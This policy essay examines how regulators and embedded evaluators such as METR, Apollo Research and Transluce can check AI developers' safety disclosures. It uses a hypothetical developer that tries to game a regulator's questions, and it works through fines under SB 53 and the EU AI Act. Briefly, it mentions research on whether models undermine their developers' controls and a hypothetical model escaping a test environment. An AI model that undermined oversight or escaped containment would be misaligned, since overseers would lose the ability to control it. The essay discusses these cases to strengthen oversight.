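Two imaginary developers file this text. The first runs the test every two weeks during training. In March its model solved 52 percent of the problems, and the developer stopped training the next morning and resumed 19 days later with new safeguards. The second runs the test only after training ends, when it is too late to stop it. The regulator passes the first developer and fails the second.

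It then asks every developer five questions:

1. Which result on which test makes you pause?
2. When did you run the test while training your latest model, and what were the results?
3. Who decides, and who can overrule that person?
4. When did you last pause, and for how long?
5. What have you changed since the last version of this answer, and why?

Dogwood wants to satisfy all this without changing anything it does. A program runs the hacking test every two weeks during training, but nobody acts on the scores. The latest model reached 38 percent. Dogwood has never paused and doesn't want to.

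| What Dogwood tries | Does it get through? |
|---|---|
| Repeating "as appropriate" | No, because it doesn't answer the questions |
| Setting the trigger at 95 percent | Yes, but readers can see how far it is above 38 percent |
| Letting the chief executive overrule the head of safety | Yes, and readers can see the arrangement but not how the chief executive would use it |
| Pausing one training run while work continues on a copy of the model | Yes, unless the regulator also asks what a pause stops |
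| Continuing to test the model without the software tools a real hacker would give it | Yes, and the answers don't reveal it |
| Inventing a pause last year | Yes, unless someone checks the training records, but it is a plain lie |

The redraft is still an improvement. A trigger of 95 percent is a promise that Dogwood could break, and customers or lawmakers can compare it with a competitor's 50 percent. If Dogwood had not been running the test during training, it would have had to start running it, admit that it wasn't, or lie.

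The fourth question is the weakest because both Dogwood and a careful developer whose models have never reached its trigger can truthfully answer "never". The regulator could instead ask for a dated record of a rehearsal in which staff stop a training run and time how long it takes. Dogwood would then have to rehearse or admit that it hadn't, although a company that has rehearsed may still decide not to stop a run when a model reaches the trigger.

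The regulator could also add questions about the copied model and the missing tools. But if Dogwood replied that it had tested the model "with appropriate tools", the regulator would know no more than before, and if it named the tools, few readers would know whether a skilled tester could get better results with them. The dates and scores in Dogwood's answers are all real, but a score of 38 percent could mean either that the model isn't very good at hacking or that Dogwood didn't try very hard to find out. Someone else would have to run the test to tell which.

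## Checking the facts behind the text

Dogwood's score of 38 percent on its own hacking test could mean that its model is weak or that its testers didn't try very hard. An outsider could find out which by giving the model the tools a real hacker would use and running the test again. An outsider who spent an afternoon with Cedar's purchasing staff would learn that nobody there scores suppliers. But such checks deter a firm from lying only if someone has the access to make them and the firm loses something when it is caught.

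### What a lie costs in California

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written after the governor signed it, the ban also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and whether it follows its own framework. The ban exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

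Suppose Dogwood has annual revenue of $10 billion and writes in a system card that its testers had the same tools as a skilled hacker. They didn't, because a proper test would have cost another $3 million. The most Dogwood can expect to pay is

expected penalty = chance that the state proves the lie × number of violations × $1 million

The last column of the table uses the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, which for a company of this size is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

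| Chance of proof | SB 53, one violation | SB 53, ten violations | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $10,000 | $100,000 | $3 million |
| 5 percent | $50,000 | $500,000 | $15 million |
| 20 percent | $200,000 | $2 million | $60 million |
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $5 million | $150 million |
| 100 percent | $1 million | $10 million | $300 million |

With one violation in California, lying costs less than testing even if the state is certain to prove the lie. The maximum fine is $1 million, which Dogwood takes in every 53 minutes. With ten violations, or one under the original $10 million cap, lying would cost more than testing if the chance of proof were above 30 percent. Under the European maximum, that threshold would be 1 percent.

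But Dogwood may worry less about the fine than about losing a large customer or being sued by investors if the lie came out. Either could cost it far more than $3 million, whoever exposed the lie, so a low fine makes other ways of exposing it more important.

The good-faith exception makes a lie harder to prove. If the state discovered 20 percent of such lies but could overcome the claim of good faith in only half of those cases, it would prove 10 percent of the lies. But a developer has to meet both parts of the exception. A manager who sincerely believed the testers had the right tools, but never asked them, might fail the second part.

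Honest developers need some protection of this kind. A careful company that publishes 300 figures in a system card and gets 1 percent of them wrong has made three false statements. Anthropic corrected similar mistakes in its Fable 5 card. If every material slip could bring a fine, lawyers would advise publishing fewer figures.

### Why the ban can encourage vagueness

Even with the exception, a developer can reduce its risk by making fewer statements that could turn out to be false. In the comments on the SB 53 summary, one reader argued that the ban would discourage AI companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. The summary's author replied that the law also makes them publish a framework and a risk summary for each model, so they can't stay silent. The reader answered that interviews and blog posts are still voluntary.

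Both have a point, but a developer can also be vague in the documents it has to publish. Dogwood could write that its testers used "appropriate tools", which would be much harder to prove false than its claim about a skilled hacker's tools. SB 53 doesn't require a more demanding format, either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers comply if their system cards already disclose the required information. Developers may also redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they justify the redactions.

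A ban on false statements therefore works best alongside questions that require dates, scores and names. Someone still has to check the answers.

### Letting outsiders see the evidence

In a May review, METR (2026) used its access to unpublished material to check the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

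METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it relied on evidence outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A ban on false statements would do little here, because the conclusion seems to have been true but poorly supported in the report.

The terms of some of METR's later work for Anthropic gave the company a lot of control. When METR summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but didn't, and it made no redactions.

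In October, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

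OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On November 16, the company announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms also bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

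Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week review, starting in December, of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Assessor | What it can see | What the developer can keep out of print | What the assessor can reveal about the limits |
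|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Internal tools and staff | Set categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and researchers | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody else can confirm | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
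| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

The restriction on internal models is the most serious of these, because customers and independent researchers can't test a model that OpenAI uses only internally, as they can a released one. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone outside the company's management will read them.

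Critics also objected to the limits on assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

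### What "not yet by a factor of 2" left out

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

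In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so a prosecutor would have had trouble proving it false. It was still misleading in one respect, because readers couldn't tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.97 or 1.3, though METR could because it had the figures. Its correction came about three months after the report, a long time in such a fast-moving field.

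METR separately estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the estimate and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

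Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. That right was broader than the one in the terms Anthropic announced in October, perhaps because work on the assessment had begun in August.

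Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

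There is a serious reason for the redactions. If METR is worried about how fast AI is advancing, it has little reason to want every competitor to learn Anthropic's research methods. But readers who previously had to trust Anthropic's summary of the evidence now have to trust METR's. METR itself wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

One solution is to let public officials see the evidence in confidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

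### Powers that a developer can't take back

Anthropic and OpenAI both invited their assessors and could presumably decline to renew the arrangements, but a regulator doesn't need an invitation. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and if these aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

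The Commission can fine providers that refuse access, and those that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence. Because the rule covers incomplete information, it partly solves the problem of vagueness. If the Commission asked Dogwood which tools its testers had used, answering "appropriate tools" could itself be a violation.

These powers have been in force for only four months, so there is little experience to judge them by. The Commission has to know what to ask and needs staff who can tell a good test from a poor one. It may learn things it can't publish, and the public would then again have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence.

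American states have weaker powers. The American Enterprise Institute compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside evaluation. New York's RAISE Act relies on disclosure and fast reporting. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

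### Incidents and employees

A developer can describe its containment measures very well, but if a model escapes from a test environment, either part of the description was wrong or the measures weren't enough. Incident reports are therefore a useful check on a framework, however closely it matches the template.

California's version of this check is mostly private. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes only an anonymized annual summary. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Lawmakers had at first wanted the public to see the assessments of these risks. The office could still compare the incident reports with the risk summaries. If a developer's summary stayed the same after three incidents, the office would have good reason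 to ask whether anyone had updated it.

The main weakness is that the developer has to notice an incident and report it. The law also has gaps, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

Employees can reveal problems that the company would rather not report. At Dogwood, for example, the testers would know that they never had the tools a real hacker would have. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company.

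Even a small chance that each of them speaks up can add up. If 20 people know about the lie and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

If each person has a 5 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does rises to 64 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, but colleagues often stay silent together. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, so Dogwood's testers would not be covered if they worked for an outside company.

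### When assessors have a checklist too

Assessors can also fall into matching a template, since they may have a list of items to confirm and may depend on the company they are judging. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to be a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, because Anthropic can end METR's role whenever it likes.

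That last objection is hard to answer. METR's reviews of the February and August risk reports are some evidence against bias, though, because METR published criticisms that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. The reviews don't show how METR would behave if its findings threatened a major product launch, or how a less careful assessor would behave even without that pressure.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Not long before, the Ministry of Defence had obtained a safety case, a document arguing from evidence that the Nimrod was acceptably safe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how this happened.

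BAE Systems did most of the analysis. It handed over its work with about 40 percent of the hazards still "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

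QinetiQ worked for the ministry, not for BAE, but the ministry's project team also wanted the document finished, and QinetiQ had little to gain by holding it up. So it isn't enough for someone other than the document's author to pay the assessor. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents focused on the main risks. He also recommended a stronger, independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

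AI developers now write safety cases too. Transluce will read some of OpenAI's, examine transcripts from earlier tests, and run some of its own tests on the models. The transcripts and tests make it harder to approve a good document about a badly tested model. METR's work on acceleration relied on records and interviews, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. That was reasonable for measuring the pace of research, but it wouldn't be enough for judging whether a model is safe.

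Assessors also have a template. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This should make assessments easier to compare, if assessors report the access they actually had.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make assessors more reliable. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. For about half the plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants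 reduced their pollution.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors. A regulator could instead assign assessors from an approved list, charge all developers a fee to pay for them, and have a second team repeat a few of the tests. Repeating these tests would in one way be easier than rechecking a factory chimney, because the second team could run the same test on a saved copy of the same model.
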